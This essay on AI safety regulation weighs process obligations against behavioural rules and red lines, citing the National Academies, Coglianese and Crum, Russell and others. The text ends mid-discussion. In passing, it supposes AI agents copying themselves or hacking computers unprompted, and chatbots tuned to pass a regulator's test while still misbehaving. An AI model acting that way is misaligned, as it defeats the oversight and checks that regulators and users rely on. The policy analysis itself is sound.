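# Process obligations in place of behavioural safety rules for general-purpose AI

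## Rules for the developer and rules for the model

General-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different products. A government that wants these models to be safe has two broad options. It can impose a process obligation, which is a legal duty on the developer to carry out and document certain steps, such as assessing risks, choosing safeguards and reporting incidents, whatever the model then does. Or it can set a behavioural rule, which is a legal requirement on what the model may or must do, and which the developer breaches when the model behaves otherwise. The developer is responsible for the breach in both cases. A regulator enforcing a process obligation has to prove that the developer left out a step or did it badly, whereas one enforcing a behavioural rule has to prove that the model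 produced the wrong output.

Most laws on general-purpose AI, including the European Union's AI Act, rely mainly on process obligations. These may not give the public the safely behaving models it presumably wants, because a developer can follow a procedure faithfully and still release a dangerous model. But a rule about behaviour is of little use if nobody can state it precisely or check whether a model meets it.

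### Four ways to write a safety rule

Regulators of pipelines and offshore oil platforms faced much the same choice long before anyone regulated AI. The US federal pipeline safety agency asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government, how regulators should choose among kinds of rule when the accidents they want to prevent are rare and catastrophic. *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, the second chapter of the Academies' 2018 report, classifies rules in two ways. A rule can require a means (install a particular type of valve) or an end (keep sulphur dioxide emissions below a limit). It can also address one contributor to a problem (the micro level) or the problem as a whole (the macro level).

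Combining the two distinctions gives four types of regulation. Prescriptive rules (micro-means) require specific actions or equipment. Performance standards (micro-ends) set a measurable result and leave the means to the firm. Management-based regulation (macro-means) requires firms to plan, assess and control their own risks, and the regulator checks that they do. General duties and liability (macro-ends) hold firms responsible for the ultimate harm. US law, for example, requires employers to keep their workplaces free from recognised hazards but does not specify how.

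Officials often call management-based rules "performance-based". *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017), an article in The Regulatory Review by a member of the committee and its staff director, rejects that label because such rules require a management system but no demonstrable reduction in the risk of a major accident.

Suppose a legislature wants to stop chatbots from giving users instructions for self-harm. It could write the rule in any of the four ways. The wording and numbers below are hypothetical.

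| Type of rule | Text of the rule | Who writes its content | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive rule | Install a filter that blocks any prompt containing a term on the agency's list and shows the number of a crisis line instead. | The agency, down to the list of terms. | The filter is absent or lets a listed term through, even if no user comes to harm. |
| Performance standard | On the agency's test of 5,000 requests, the chatbot may give self-harm instructions no more than five times. | The agency sets the test and the limit; the developer chooses how to meet them. | The chatbot gives instructions six times or more in the test. |
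| Management-based rule | Assess the risk that the chatbot will give self-harm instructions, adopt and test safeguards suited to that risk, keep records, and review the plan every year. | The legislature or agency lists the steps; the developer decides what the plan contains. | The developer skips a step, keeps no record of it, or does it inadequately. |
| General duty with liability | Keep the chatbot free from recognised dangers of self-harm to its users, and compensate anyone it injures. | The legislature names the outcome; courts give it content case by case. | A recognised danger remains, or a user suffers harm that the chatbot caused. |

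The management-based version is a process obligation, and the performance standard is a behavioural rule. The prescriptive rule and the general duty fit these categories less neatly. A single prescriptive rule can cover both the developer's conduct, by requiring it to install a filter, and the model's behaviour, by requiring the chatbot to display a crisis-line number. A general duty works as a behavioural rule only to the extent that a court treats the harmful output, rather than any carelessness behind it, as the breach.

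The National Academies list the usual strengths and weaknesses of each approach. Prescriptive rules are clear and easy to check, but they target conduct far removed from the harm. In the example, the filter misses a teenager who avoids the listed words and may block a nurse who asks about overdose thresholds. Performance standards target something closer to the harm, but they depend on reliable measurement. Management-based rules suit outcomes that regulators cannot easily measure, provided the agency employs people who can judge each firm's plan. Liability targets the harm directly, but firms may underestimate it because they expect no incident or because bankruptcy caps what they would pay. The National Academies observe that regulators tend to combine management requirements with narrower rules on specific sources of risk. Lawmakers can therefore choose between process and behaviour clause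 by clause within a single statute.

### Obligations of means and obligations of result

Lawyers have long drawn a similar distinction between obligations of means, which require someone to take proper steps, and obligations of result, which require them to achieve the outcome. A doctor who treats a patient with due care has met her obligation even if the patient dies, but a carrier who loses a parcel has failed to meet his, however careful he was. UNIDROIT (2016), an intergovernmental institute that drafts model rules of private law, included both kinds in its *Principles of International Commercial Contracts*, which measure proper steps by the effort a reasonable person of the same kind would make in the same circumstances.

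Contracts do not always make clear which kind of obligation they contain. The next article of the Principles, reproduced in UNILEX's *Selected Bibliography by Article*, lists factors for deciding, including the risk normally involved in achieving the result and the other party's ability to influence performance. Both would favour a chatbot's developer, who cannot be sure of preventing every harmful answer and does not write the user's prompts. But these are defaults for commercial contracts. A legislature can still impose an obligation of result, which makes the developer liable even for failures that reasonable care would not have prevented.

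An obligation of means can still be strict. In July 2019, news media revealed that hackers had broken into the systems of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and that personal data had appeared on the internet. The attack affected more than six million people, one of whom sued for 1,000 leva (about €510) under EU data protection law, which requires organisations to take security measures appropriate to the risk. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the breach alone did not prove the agency's measures inappropriate, because the law sets up a system for managing risk and does not claim to eliminate it.

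That part of the ruling favours the organisation, but the judges put the burden of proof on the agency, which had to show that its measures were appropriate. They also told national courts to examine what the measures contained, how the agency applied them and what effect they had in practice. An expert's report could not automatically settle the matter. The ruling concerns data security, so it applies to AI only by analogy, but a court that took the same approach to a chatbot would be unlikely to excuse a developer merely because it had a plan on file.

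A duty to produce a document can be an obligation of result, even though it regulates process. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an opinion on states' climate duties and distinguished obligations of conduct (its term for obligations of means) from obligations of result. According to A&O Shearman's *The ICJ and the climate crisis*, a law firm's summary, the court counted the duty to adopt national policies as an obligation of result. The required result is the policy itself, and its effect on the climate is a separate question. Similarly, a developer who must publish a risk assessment and publishes none has breached the duty, however diligent it was. Publishing a poor assessment is a breach only if the law also demands adequate measures. If the law requires only publication, a court has no basis for reviewing the assessment's quality.

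### Why model behaviour resists specification

A legislature that preferred a behavioural rule would find it hard to write one for general-purpose models, partly because nobody can list all their uses. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, compare these models to a Swiss army knife and cite a study that identified at least a hundred categories of use. Users can type anything, and slight changes in wording produce different answers. Developers add safeguards against questions about self-harm, but users can sometimes get round them with cleverly worded prompts, a practice called jailbreaking. A test of 5,000 requests, or even five million, therefore samples an open-ended range of inputs.

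A model acquires its behaviour during training, rather than from answers written by programmers. An algorithm adjusts the numerical settings of a neural network, hundreds of billions of them in some language models, until the network does well on its task. In the process, the model can pick up traits from its training data that no engineer asked for, such as a tendency to offensive or racist output. No single line of code governs how the model responds to questions about self-harm, so an inspector cannot look it up. Coglianese and Crum add that developers cannot create exactly the same model twice, and that slight changes in the data can alter behaviour. A test result for one version may therefore not hold for the next.

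Harm also depends on who is reading, and where. An experienced lawyer should notice an invented court case that a prisoner representing himself would probably miss. The same list of lethal doses can be useful to a toxicologist and dangerous to a person in crisis, and the model often has only the text to go on. A rule that forbids the list outright deprives the toxicologist of it, while a rule that forbids it "where harmful" leaves whoever applies the rule to decide when it is harmful.

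For these reasons, Coglianese and Crum favour management-based regulation. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, they class fixed "guardrails" as micro-means or micro-ends rules and consider them a poor fit for AI. The difficulties rule out a complete specification of safe behaviour, but a ban on one recognisable kind of output is much easier to draft. Coglianese and Crum also allow that performance standards might work where somebody uses a general model for a single well-defined task, though such a task can grow quickly. In their example, a restaurant installs a model to take orders, and customers soon ask it about life-threatening allergens.

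### Constraints at each level of control

Systems safety engineering, the study of how accidents arise in complex technical systems, suggests that process obligations and behavioural rules need not be rivals. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control. She argues that accidents happen when nobody has imposed or enforced the constraints that keep a system out of dangerous states.

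One of her illustrations is a batch chemical reactor in England. The programmers were told that if any fault occurred, the computer should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. Catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water, when a signal reported low oil in a gearbox. As instructed, the computer sounded the alarm and kept the water flow low. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere. No component had failed, but the design lacked a constraint on behaviour requiring the water valve always to open before the catalyst valve.

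Someone has to write a constraint like that, and someone else has to make sure they do. Leveson and Stephanopoulos therefore extend the idea from constraints on the engineered process up through operations management to regulation and legislation. Each level limits the one below it and needs reports from below to check whether the limits hold. For AI, the regulator constrains the firm, and the firm constrains the model through training, filters and monitoring.

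On this view, every safe model operates under limits on its behaviour, whatever form the law takes, and a process obligation lets the developer write those limits. This is reasonable because people close to a system learn of changes sooner, and official standards can take years to revise. But the arrangement can also fail in more places. The developer may overlook a hazard, as the designers of the reactor did. It may see the hazard but set too weak a limit, or set a good limit that its training methods do not reliably enforce. The regulator may also receive reports with too little detail to reveal any of these failures.

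### Four questions for every rule

Four questions apply to any rule on AI: who writes the standard, what counts as a breach, whether an outsider can check for one, and whether compliance correlates with safe behaviour.

The table of chatbot rules covers the first two questions for each type. The performance standard does well on the third, at least in theory, because anyone who has the test and access to the chatbot can check compliance. A management-based rule is harder to check from outside because the evidence is in the developer's files. An outsider needs the right to see those files and enough expertise to tell a serious risk assessment from a superficial one.

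The fourth question is the hardest for process obligations. The National Academies note two features of management-based rules that together explain why. Such rules set no specific limit on the level of risk, and they do not let a firm substitute some other action for the required ones. It follows that compliance and safety can come apart in both directions, as they do here under the management-based version of the self-harm rule:

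| | The chatbot withholds self-harm instructions | The chatbot gives self-harm instructions |
|---|---|---|
| The developer complies | The developer assesses the risk and tests its safeguards, and the safeguards work. | The developer takes every required step with proper care, but users find a wording that defeats the safeguards. There is no breach. |
| The developer breaches | The developer assesses nothing and keeps no records, and the chatbot happens to refuse all such requests. There is a breach all the same. | The developer skips the assessment and releases the chatbot without safeguards. |

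The lower left-hand cell makes some sense, because if nobody has tested the chatbot, nobody, including the developer, knows that it is safe, and the next version may behave differently. The upper right-hand cell is the more serious problem, because people come to harm without any breach of the law.

Behavioural rules also have mismatches. A developer can tune a chatbot to pass the agency's test, yet it may still give instructions in reply to wordings outside the test. Coglianese and Crum warn that firms required by law to disclose test results may similarly find ways to score well without doing as much about the real problem. A general duty with strict liability ties the breach most closely to the harm, but the developer is penalised only after someone has been hurt. Under process obligations, the number of developers in the upper right-hand cell is an empirical matter. It will depend a good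 deal on whether anyone examines the quality of the steps, as the judges required in the Bulgarian case, or only checks that the developer took them.

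## The argument for process duties and the argument for red lines

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told reporters in Hong Kong in January 2025 that safety is hard to define for general-purpose AI because it can fail in too many ways. Coglianese and Crum start from much the same observation and conclude that the law should make developers manage their own risks. Russell concluded instead that regulators can at least write down some things a system must never do, as Gu (2025) reported in *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety*. Such a limit, called a red line, is a named behaviour or use of AI that the law forbids outright.

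### From variety to risk management

Across their two papers, Coglianese and Crum argue roughly as follows:

1. General-purpose models have more uses than any regulator could list, and so more ways of causing harm.
2. A performance standard works only if the regulator can define the outcome it wants and test for it.
3. Developers understand their models, and what users do with them, better than regulators do.
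4. Management-based regulation has reduced harm in other industries whose products and plants vary a great deal.
5. Regulators should therefore rely mainly on duties to manage risk.

Under the law Coglianese and Crum have in mind, a developer's risk plan would name specific practices, such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and users would have a channel for reporting harm. Officials or outside auditors would inspect both the plan and what the developer did under it. If a type of model had already caused trouble, the regulator could require developers to get their plans approved. Coglianese and Crum call this approach "arguably the only regulatory strategy equipped" to deal with such variety.

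AI has a wide variety of uses. Coglianese and Crum cite a study that counted more than 1,300 non-military uses in the US federal government alone in 2023. This variety rules out a complete specification of safe behaviour, but a few prohibitions do not need one.

Their own comparison with knives supports this. Nobody can list everything people do with knives, yet airport rules keep almost every blade out of the cabin, and many governments restrict carrying switchblades or blades over a certain length. The drafters of those rules had to understand only the kind of conduct they wanted to stop.

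In a footnote, Coglianese and Crum consider treating a model as an agent instead of a tool. They compare it to an expert who performs highly varied tasks, and they think the problem of variety remains. But the law has long governed people whose work varies. A solicitor is prohibited from forging documents and stealing from clients whatever task she is doing, even though no statute lists what she may do in a working day.

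In their best example of a fixed rule going wrong, a legislature bans developers from using racial variables. A model could still learn to discriminate from postcodes, and the ban might stop developers from noticing. This is a good reason to distrust rules on how developers build models, but a weaker reason to distrust rules on results. A rule against discriminatory decisions would also cover the model that relied on postcodes, provided somebody could measure the discrimination.

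In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum accept that a regulation might include some behavioural rules, such as requiring a chatbot to answer a request for self-harm instructions with details of a crisis line, alongside the developer's general duty to manage risk. So they disagree with Russell partly about how many such rules a legislature could write well.

### Measuring for a standard and measuring for an assessment

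To assess a risk, a developer must find out how often its model misbehaves and in what circumstances. It will mostly use the same kinds of test that a regulator would use to enforce a performance standard. If a behaviour is too hard to measure for a standard, a risk assessment of it is likely to be weak.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why testing became harder when models became general. Developers train a task-specific tool, such as one that predicts whether a borrower will repay, to do one thing, so evaluators know what to measure and what range of inputs to try. A second team with the same data and metrics can reproduce the result. Language models learn by predicting missing text, which gives evaluators no obvious target. Evaluators instead test general abilities such as reasoning, using sets of questions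 that often bear little resemblance to what people ask in practice. Companies that build on the model can then change its behaviour through prompts or fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose).

Process obligations can depend on the same poor measurements as performance standards, as the one in SB 1047 would have. This Californian bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm. Wang and colleagues object that testing the model alone leaves out the users, products and organisations that help determine whether harm occurs.

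Still, poor measurement undermines a standard more than it undermines a process duty. Suppose a developer's tests find self-harm instructions in anything from one to twenty of every 10,000 risky conversations, depending on how the testers phrase their requests. A regulator could not fairly enforce a limit of ten on that evidence. The developer might still notice that long conversations go wrong more often than short ones and add a safeguard for them. It could also learn from complaints after release. However, neither the developer nor the regulator would know how dangerous the model remained.

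Coglianese and Crum illustrate the benefits of risk management with a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing the street at night. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier but could not determine what she was or whether she would cross the car's path. The human monitor, who was allegedly watching television on her phone, did not intervene in time. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's plan might have led to more night-time testing and prevented the crash.

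That is possible, but a performance standard for detecting pedestrians in the dark would have led to the same tests and also set a result the car had to achieve. Coglianese and Crum themselves say that AI-assisted brakes should pass the ordinary test for brakes. They think management-based rules are most needed where nobody can say what a good test result would be. An outside reviewer would also find it harder to know which tests to ask for in those cases.

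### What developers know and what they want

Developers do know more about their own models than government testers. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes this advantage in elicitation, the use of prompts, tools and extra training to bring out abilities that a model does not show in ordinary use. The best technique can differ from model to model, and a developer's staff know which ones work on theirs. A government tester without this knowledge may conclude that a model cannot do something when it can.

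Coglianese and Crum argue that firms are better placed than regulators "assuming they have the right incentives". Their argument depends heavily on that condition. A developer might discover that its chatbot becomes less careful in very long conversations. The obvious fix would be to cut those conversations short, but they are the ones that keep customers subscribing. The developer would know more than any regulator and have a commercial reason not to act. If the law requires it to assess and document the risk, an auditor may see the finding. But unless the law also requires adequate safeguards, the developer can record the risk and accept it.

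In one social media case, companies' own rules failed to protect a user. A London coroner found that social media contributed to the suicide of a 14-year-old girl after algorithms on several platforms recommended content about suicide and self-harm to her. According to press reports that Coglianese and Crum cite, a senior executive at Pinterest said the app was "not safe" when the girl used it, and other people thought the material was inconsistent with the companies' content policies.

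Coglianese and Crum distinguish a firm that wants the wrong thing from one that wants the right thing but has trained its tool badly. Compulsory risk management should help most in the second case, because the developer wants to find the fault. It will do much less when the developer is content with the fault. Coglianese and Crum recognise the danger that firms will go "through the motions", and call for audits to prevent it. But an auditor needs some idea of what an adequate safeguard is, and they leave much of that to the firm's plan.

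Their remaining premise is that management-based regulation has worked elsewhere. They cite lower toxic air pollution in US states with planning laws and fewer food-borne illnesses after food-safety planning rules, but add that good results are never guaranteed. Researchers could count emissions and illnesses in those cases, but would find it harder to tell whether risk plans had made general-purpose models safer, for the same reasons that make standards difficult to write.

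### Russell's proposal and the Global Call

Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, said his recent research focuses on how people can keep power, forever, over entities that will eventually be more powerful than they are. This concern helps explain why he wants more than risk management, since a developer that does not know how to control a system cannot make it safe by planning carefully.

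Russell has proposed a set of prohibitions and a burden of proof on developers, and a legislature could adopt either without the other. Fortune (2023) reported that he wanted governments around the world to ban "unallowable behaviors", such as AI systems replicating themselves or hacking into another person's computer, and to impose sanctions for breaches. In a statement published on a US senator's website, he wrote that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe.

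A prohibition on its own works like much of criminal law, in that the developer releases its model and faces a penalty if the model does something prohibited. A burden of proof works more like aircraft certification, where the manufacturer has to satisfy the regulator before the aircraft enters service. To meet that burden, the developer would have to run tests, document them and argue from the results. These are all process obligations, and engineers call the resulting argument a safety case. Unlike with Coglianese and Crum's risk plan, the regulator would specify in advance which behaviour the argument has to rule out.

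Some bans called "red lines" are not behavioural rules in the sense used here. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) includes both harmful uses of AI by people and harmful autonomous behaviour by AI systems. A ban on using AI for blackmail applies to the blackmailer, and the police can enforce it without showing that the developer was at fault. A ban on self-replication needs a different target, since a system might copy itself without anyone telling it to.

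The campaign for red lines became international in September 2025, when more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Russell's research centre at Berkeley was one of the organisers. The signatories asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. They gave examples of red lines but left the choice to governments. As of early October 2026, governments do not appear to have reached an agreement.

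The choice of lines may be a large part of the difficulty. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) sets out proposals from a discussion on this subject. The participants covered seven areas:

- large-scale manipulation, psychological exploitation and children's safety
- loss of control over AI systems
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
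- offensive cyber capabilities
- autonomous control of critical infrastructure
- lethal autonomous weapons and military escalation
- human rights and justice

The specific red lines gathered notable support but not full consensus, according to The Future Society. The areas also differ greatly in how close they are to an enforceable rule. An inspector can check whether an AI system has sole control of a power station's safety valves, but "human rights and justice" would take a long time to define before anyone could check a model against it.

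### Three objections to red lines

Even the clearer examples become vague on inspection. Suppose a user asks an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer rather than only answering questions) to process 10,000 invoices, and it starts four more copies of itself to share the work. The agent has replicated itself, but this is presumably not what Russell had in mind. Companies also hire security testers to break into their networks, and a testing firm may use an AI agent to do it. A flat ban on hacking would forbid that useful work.

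Drafters can deal with some of this by forbidding only unauthorised acts, as computer misuse laws already do for people. An agent could then lawfully copy itself within the user's account, but not onto a stranger's server. This makes the rule depend on facts outside the model, such as who owns the server and what they agreed to. But courts regularly decide such questions, and a rule can be useful even if some borderline cases remain uncertain.

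Proof is a more serious problem. Suppose a model crosses a red line in a fraction *p* of all requests, and testers try *n* requests chosen at random. The chance that they see no violation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3/*p*. To be 95 per cent confident that the model crosses the line less than once in a million requests, the testers need about three million requests without a violation. A service that handles a billion requests a day could pass that test and still cross the line up to a thousand times a day.

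Even this calculation overstates the test's reliability, because it assumes that real requests resemble the test requests. Someone who wants a model to help them break into a bank will search for wordings that work. New elicitation techniques can also reveal abilities that earlier testers missed. Schuett and colleagues describe the evaluation of advanced models as "currently more art than science". A mathematical proof would avoid the sampling problem, as it does for some small computer programs, but nobody knows how to construct one for the behaviour of a large language model in the outside world.

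Supporters of red lines can reply that regulators seldom ask for certainty. A regulator could set a different tolerance for each line, far stricter for help with a biological weapon than for impersonating a human. It could also accept evidence about controls outside the model. For example, an agent with no network connection cannot break into a stranger's computer over the internet, whatever it learned in training, as long as the isolation holds. Isolation is of little help with a public chatbot, which is useful only if people can reach it.

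If developers cannot meet the burden of proof, the red line becomes a ban on releasing general-purpose models. Coglianese and Crum argue that banning these models because they pose risks would be undesirable, and doubt that it would be possible. They compare it to banning knives and all other sharp objects. A supporter of red lines might accept a delay in the most dangerous cases, such as keeping a model unreleased until its developer can show that it will not help someone start a pandemic. It is much harder to justify keeping a model from millions of users because it might occasionally pretend to be human.

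A legislature can avoid this effect by imposing the prohibition without requiring developers to prove compliance before release. Developers could then release their models and pay for any breach. The prospect of paying would deter carelessness, but a penalty after the breach would come too late to prevent a pandemic.

Process obligations do not solve the problem of proof either. A developer that cannot show its model will stay within a limit cannot honestly say in its risk assessment that the model will do so. Russell's burden of proof keeps such a model off the market, whereas a process obligation usually allows the developer to describe the uncertainty, adopt whatever safeguards it considers reasonable and release the model.

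### How specific a rule should be, and who should write it

Schuett and colleagues ask how specific each legal requirement should be and who should supply the detail, rather than choosing between process and behaviour. Requirements can range from a high-level principle, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" (frontier systems are the most capable general-purpose ones), to a detailed rule, such as a requirement to test for dangerous capabilities by a set protocol. This distinction is independent of the one between behaviour and process, since the principle here is vague but concerns the system's behaviour, and the detailed rule concerns only what the developer does.

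Their method has two steps. First, policymakers decide how specific a requirement can sensibly be. It can be more specific if the risks and the conduct that would reduce them are well understood, and if firms need legal certainty. Poorly aligned incentives also favour specific rules or close supervision. Second, they decide whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should fill in the detail, according to who has the expertise, who can update the text quickly and whose interests are closest to the public's.

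Schuett and colleagues apply this method to nine safety practices from a paper that the UK government published in 2023. Six of them give an idea of the results:

| Practice | How specific the requirement should be | Main reason | Who should supply the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A policy that ties stronger safeguards to dangerous capabilities | Abstract for now | Experts disagree on which safeguards would be adequate. | Developers, with regulators overseeing their policies |
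| Model evaluations and red-teaming | Abstract for now | The methods are new, and the best ones differ between models. | Mainly developers |
| Reporting to government and the public | Quite specific | Governments know roughly what information they need, and firms may want to withhold it. | Regulators |
| Security, including protection against theft of the model | In between | The controls are complex, but national security experts already know a lot about them. | Regulators and standards bodies |
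| Channels for reporting vulnerabilities | Fairly specific for ordinary software flaws, less so for flaws in the model | Software companies have established programmes, but flaws in models are harder to fix. | Regulators for software flaws; standards bodies and developers more for flaws in models |
| Marks that identify AI-generated content | Rather specific | Standards from other fields can serve as a starting point. | Standards bodies, using developers' expertise |

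The other three practices are research on AI risks, the prevention and monitoring of misuse, and controls on training data.

The requirements in the table that bear most directly on whether a model is dangerous are also the vaguest. The requirement to mark AI-generated content comes closest to a behavioural rule, because an outsider with the right tool can check a picture for the mark. It is also one of the more specific requirements, although Schuett and colleagues note that people can tamper with current watermarks.

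Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments begin mostly with principles, closely supervise how developers apply them, and urgently hire people who can do the supervising. Over time, the requirements should probably become more specific. The paper lists the assumptions behind this advice, including that developers' incentives do not match the public interest and that regulators have limited expertise and information. Those two assumptions alone seem to count against letting developers interpret the principles and regulators judge the result. The advice therefore also relies on the assumption that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules.

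That assumption is plausible up to a point. A regulator that can compare five developers' safety policies will notice if one developer has left out a risk that the other four consider serious. It will have more trouble if all five have set their thresholds too high. To object, it would need its own view of where the thresholds should be, and it would then know enough to write at least part of the rule.

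Specific rules also have problems. Firms can exploit them, and Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen diesel scandal, in which the company gamed an emissions test, as a stark example. They also describe how the US nuclear regulator moved from detailed requirements towards principles from the 1990s, after the requirements had proved burdensome and had not prevented the Three Mile Island accident. But that regulator initially had more expertise than the industry it supervised, whereas AI regulators have less than developers and so cannot count on being able to judge a developer's interpretation of a broad principle.

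By the same tests, a few red lines could be specific from the start. Schuett and colleagues' reasons for vagueness mostly do not apply where people understand a harm well and can name the output that causes it.

### Existing law as the behavioural standard

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue instead that developers should design AI agents to obey a broad set of existing laws, at least where the stakes are high, as in government. The agents would follow the instructions of the people they work for, but only within the law. If an official told such an agent to destroy documents that a court had ordered the department to keep, it should refuse, as a human clerk should.

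Earlier scholars mostly imagined that programmers would have to translate legal rules into code, which would have worked for only a few simple rules. O'Keefe and his co-authors point out that current models can read laws in ordinary language and reason about them. They also propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents, a change they compare to the invention of corporate personhood.

The proposal answers the first objection to red lines better than most. Legislatures and courts have already spent a long time defining fraud and unauthorised access to a computer, and an agent could work from their definitions. The proposal also covers far more conduct than a short list of red lines could.

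But legislatures wrote these laws for people. No criminal code forbids people to make unauthorised copies of themselves, so an AI's self-replication is illegal only if it involves another offence, such as breaking into a server. Many crimes require intent, and it is not obvious what would count as intent in a language model. A chatbot that recites lethal doses to a person in crisis may break no criminal law in many places. A developer would also find it as hard to prove that an agent reliably follows the law as to prove that it never crosses a red line.

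### Rules for the use and rules for the model

Wang and colleagues would also make more use of existing law, but they would generally aim it at particular uses of AI and their consequences. Laws on hiring or lending still make sense when an employer or a bank replaces a task-specific tool with a general-purpose model, because discrimination in hiring is the same wrong either way. Rules that apply to a model regardless of its use have to rely on what all its uses share, which is only technical properties such as the model's size or the computing power that went into it. These are poor guides to the harm it might do. Wang and colleagues describe such rules as broad in scope but "shallow in substance".

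Rules that single out a technology also invite evasion. EU law on genetically modified crops targeted those altered with recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to causing random mutations with radiation and chemicals, methods that may carry comparable or greater risks. A rule that applies only to models above a certain size could similarly encourage developers to build smaller models with the same dangerous abilities.

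Focusing on uses has a weakness too. Courts usually hold people liable only for harm they could foresee, and they do not blame telephone makers for crimes planned by telephone. The developer of a general-purpose model can often truthfully say that it did not foresee a particular use. If another company has fine-tuned the model, a court may also struggle to establish whose work caused the harm. Wang and colleagues do not think this excuses the developer, which still controls the systems it releases.

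They therefore allow rules on the technology itself only if rules on uses are impractical for the risk in question, if the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and if the benefits of the rule outweigh the damage it does. One of their examples is a requirement that image generators filter out intimate images of real people made without their consent. Such images do serious and well-documented harm, and anyone can make them so quickly and cheaply that punishing the makers and removing the images afterwards may not be enough. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that existing filters have only partly worked, because users find ways round them.

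Russell's ban on hacking by AI systems could arguably meet the same conditions, at least for hacking that no human requested. Ordinary criminal law works well when a person uses a model to break into a computer. But if an agent breaks in on its own initiative while carrying out a harmless task, there may be no person with the intent that the offence requires. A behavioural rule would still apply to the developer in that case, whereas a rule on use would have no obvious person to apply to.

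For biological weapons, Wang and colleagues suggest looking at every step between a bad intention and an attack. Someone who wants to release a pathogen needs knowledge, materials, a laboratory, and a lot of skill and time. Governments can screen orders for dangerous biological materials and license the people who work with them, regardless of what any model outputs. Language models can make the knowledge easier to acquire, but the physical obstacles will probably remain.

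This gives regulators an alternative to relying on the model's good behaviour, but only while those obstacles hold. Wang and colleagues warn that AI could find ways to make a weapon from materials that nobody controls. Screening orders would then offer much less protection, and safety would depend more on whether the model refused to help.

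## What process duties and performance standards achieved in other industries

Coglianese and Crum's argument relies heavily on the pollution and food-safety studies they cite, because nobody has comparable figures for general-purpose AI. Neither study isolates the effect of planning well enough for their argument.

### Plans to prevent pollution

During the 1990s, fourteen US states began requiring manufacturing plants to plan how they would prevent toxic pollution. Each plant had to review its production processes, set its own goals and procedures for reducing risk, and file public reports on its progress.

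Plants in other states had no such duty, which created a rough natural experiment. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register of large plants' annual releases, to follow just over 31,000 plants. She compared the two groups of states and controlled for other regulations, residents' environmental preferences, differences between plants and between owners, and trends unrelated to the laws. Stavins and Miller, in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, the final report on the grant that paid for the research, state that plants with a planning duty cut their releases by 30 per cent more than the others did. Plants with the duty were also more likely to take steps to reduce pollution at its source.

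*Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020), a survey of regulatory methods, reports that the advantage had disappeared once the laws had been in force for six years. The first plans may have found the cheap savings and left little for later ones to add, or planning may have turned into routine paperwork; the figures fit either explanation.

The study also cannot separate the effects of planning from those of publicity, because the same laws required both. Stavins and Miller suggest that annual progress reports helped by allowing comparisons between plants. Publicity alone seems to have done less, at least in chlorine manufacturing, where plants that had to report to the federal register were no more likely than others to adopt cleaner technology. Environmental rules did make the industry cleaner, but they did so by reducing demand from chlorine's customers, such as paper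 mills, which led old chlorine plants to close.

The recorded declines can also overstate the real ones, because plants reported their own releases, and only for chemicals they used in more than a set quantity. Stavins and Miller give the example of a plant that releases 500 pounds each of two chemicals in 1992. The next year it releases 495 pounds of the first and stops reporting the second because its use has fallen below the threshold. Recorded releases then fall from 1,000 pounds to 495, but the true total is 995 if the plant still releases the second chemical at the old rate. In Massachusetts, up to 40 per cent of the recorded decline in releases may have come from reporting gaps like this.

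The federal thresholds applied in every state, so they distort Bennear's comparison only if planning laws pushed more plants below them. That could have happened, because a plan to use less of a chemical can bring a plant below the threshold. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of state pollution plans, finds that closer monitoring could also change the releases that plants report, raising or lowering them depending on whether regulators can verify the figures.

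Even if the whole 30 per cent is real, the reason for it does not apply to every AI safeguard. In Stavins and Miller's account, plants that could cut pollution cheaply found it in their interest to do so once they had made a plan, and plants with high costs did not cut it. A factory that discovers it is wasting solvent, for example, saves money by stopping. Some AI safeguards also pay for themselves, because customers dislike a chatbot that insults them. But a developer that would lose subscribers by cutting long conversations short has no such reason to act on its assessment's findings.

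### Hazard plans for fruit juice

In October 1996 a large outbreak of illness in the United States was traced to apple juice, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided the industry needed new rules. FDA's *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP)* (2001) required juice producers to work out where in their process the juice could become dangerous and control those steps. The rule took effect between 2002 and 2004, depending on the size of the business.

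*The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule* (Minor and Parrett, 2017) estimates the rule's effect from national records of food-borne illness for 1998 to 2008. It uses difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in the regulated group with the change over the same period in a group the rule did not affect. For example, if juice illnesses fell by 300 a year while illnesses in the comparison group rose by 100, the estimated effect would be 400 fewer illnesses a year. The paper estimates that the rule prevented 462 to 508 illnesses a year and concludes that the benefits compared favourably with the cost.

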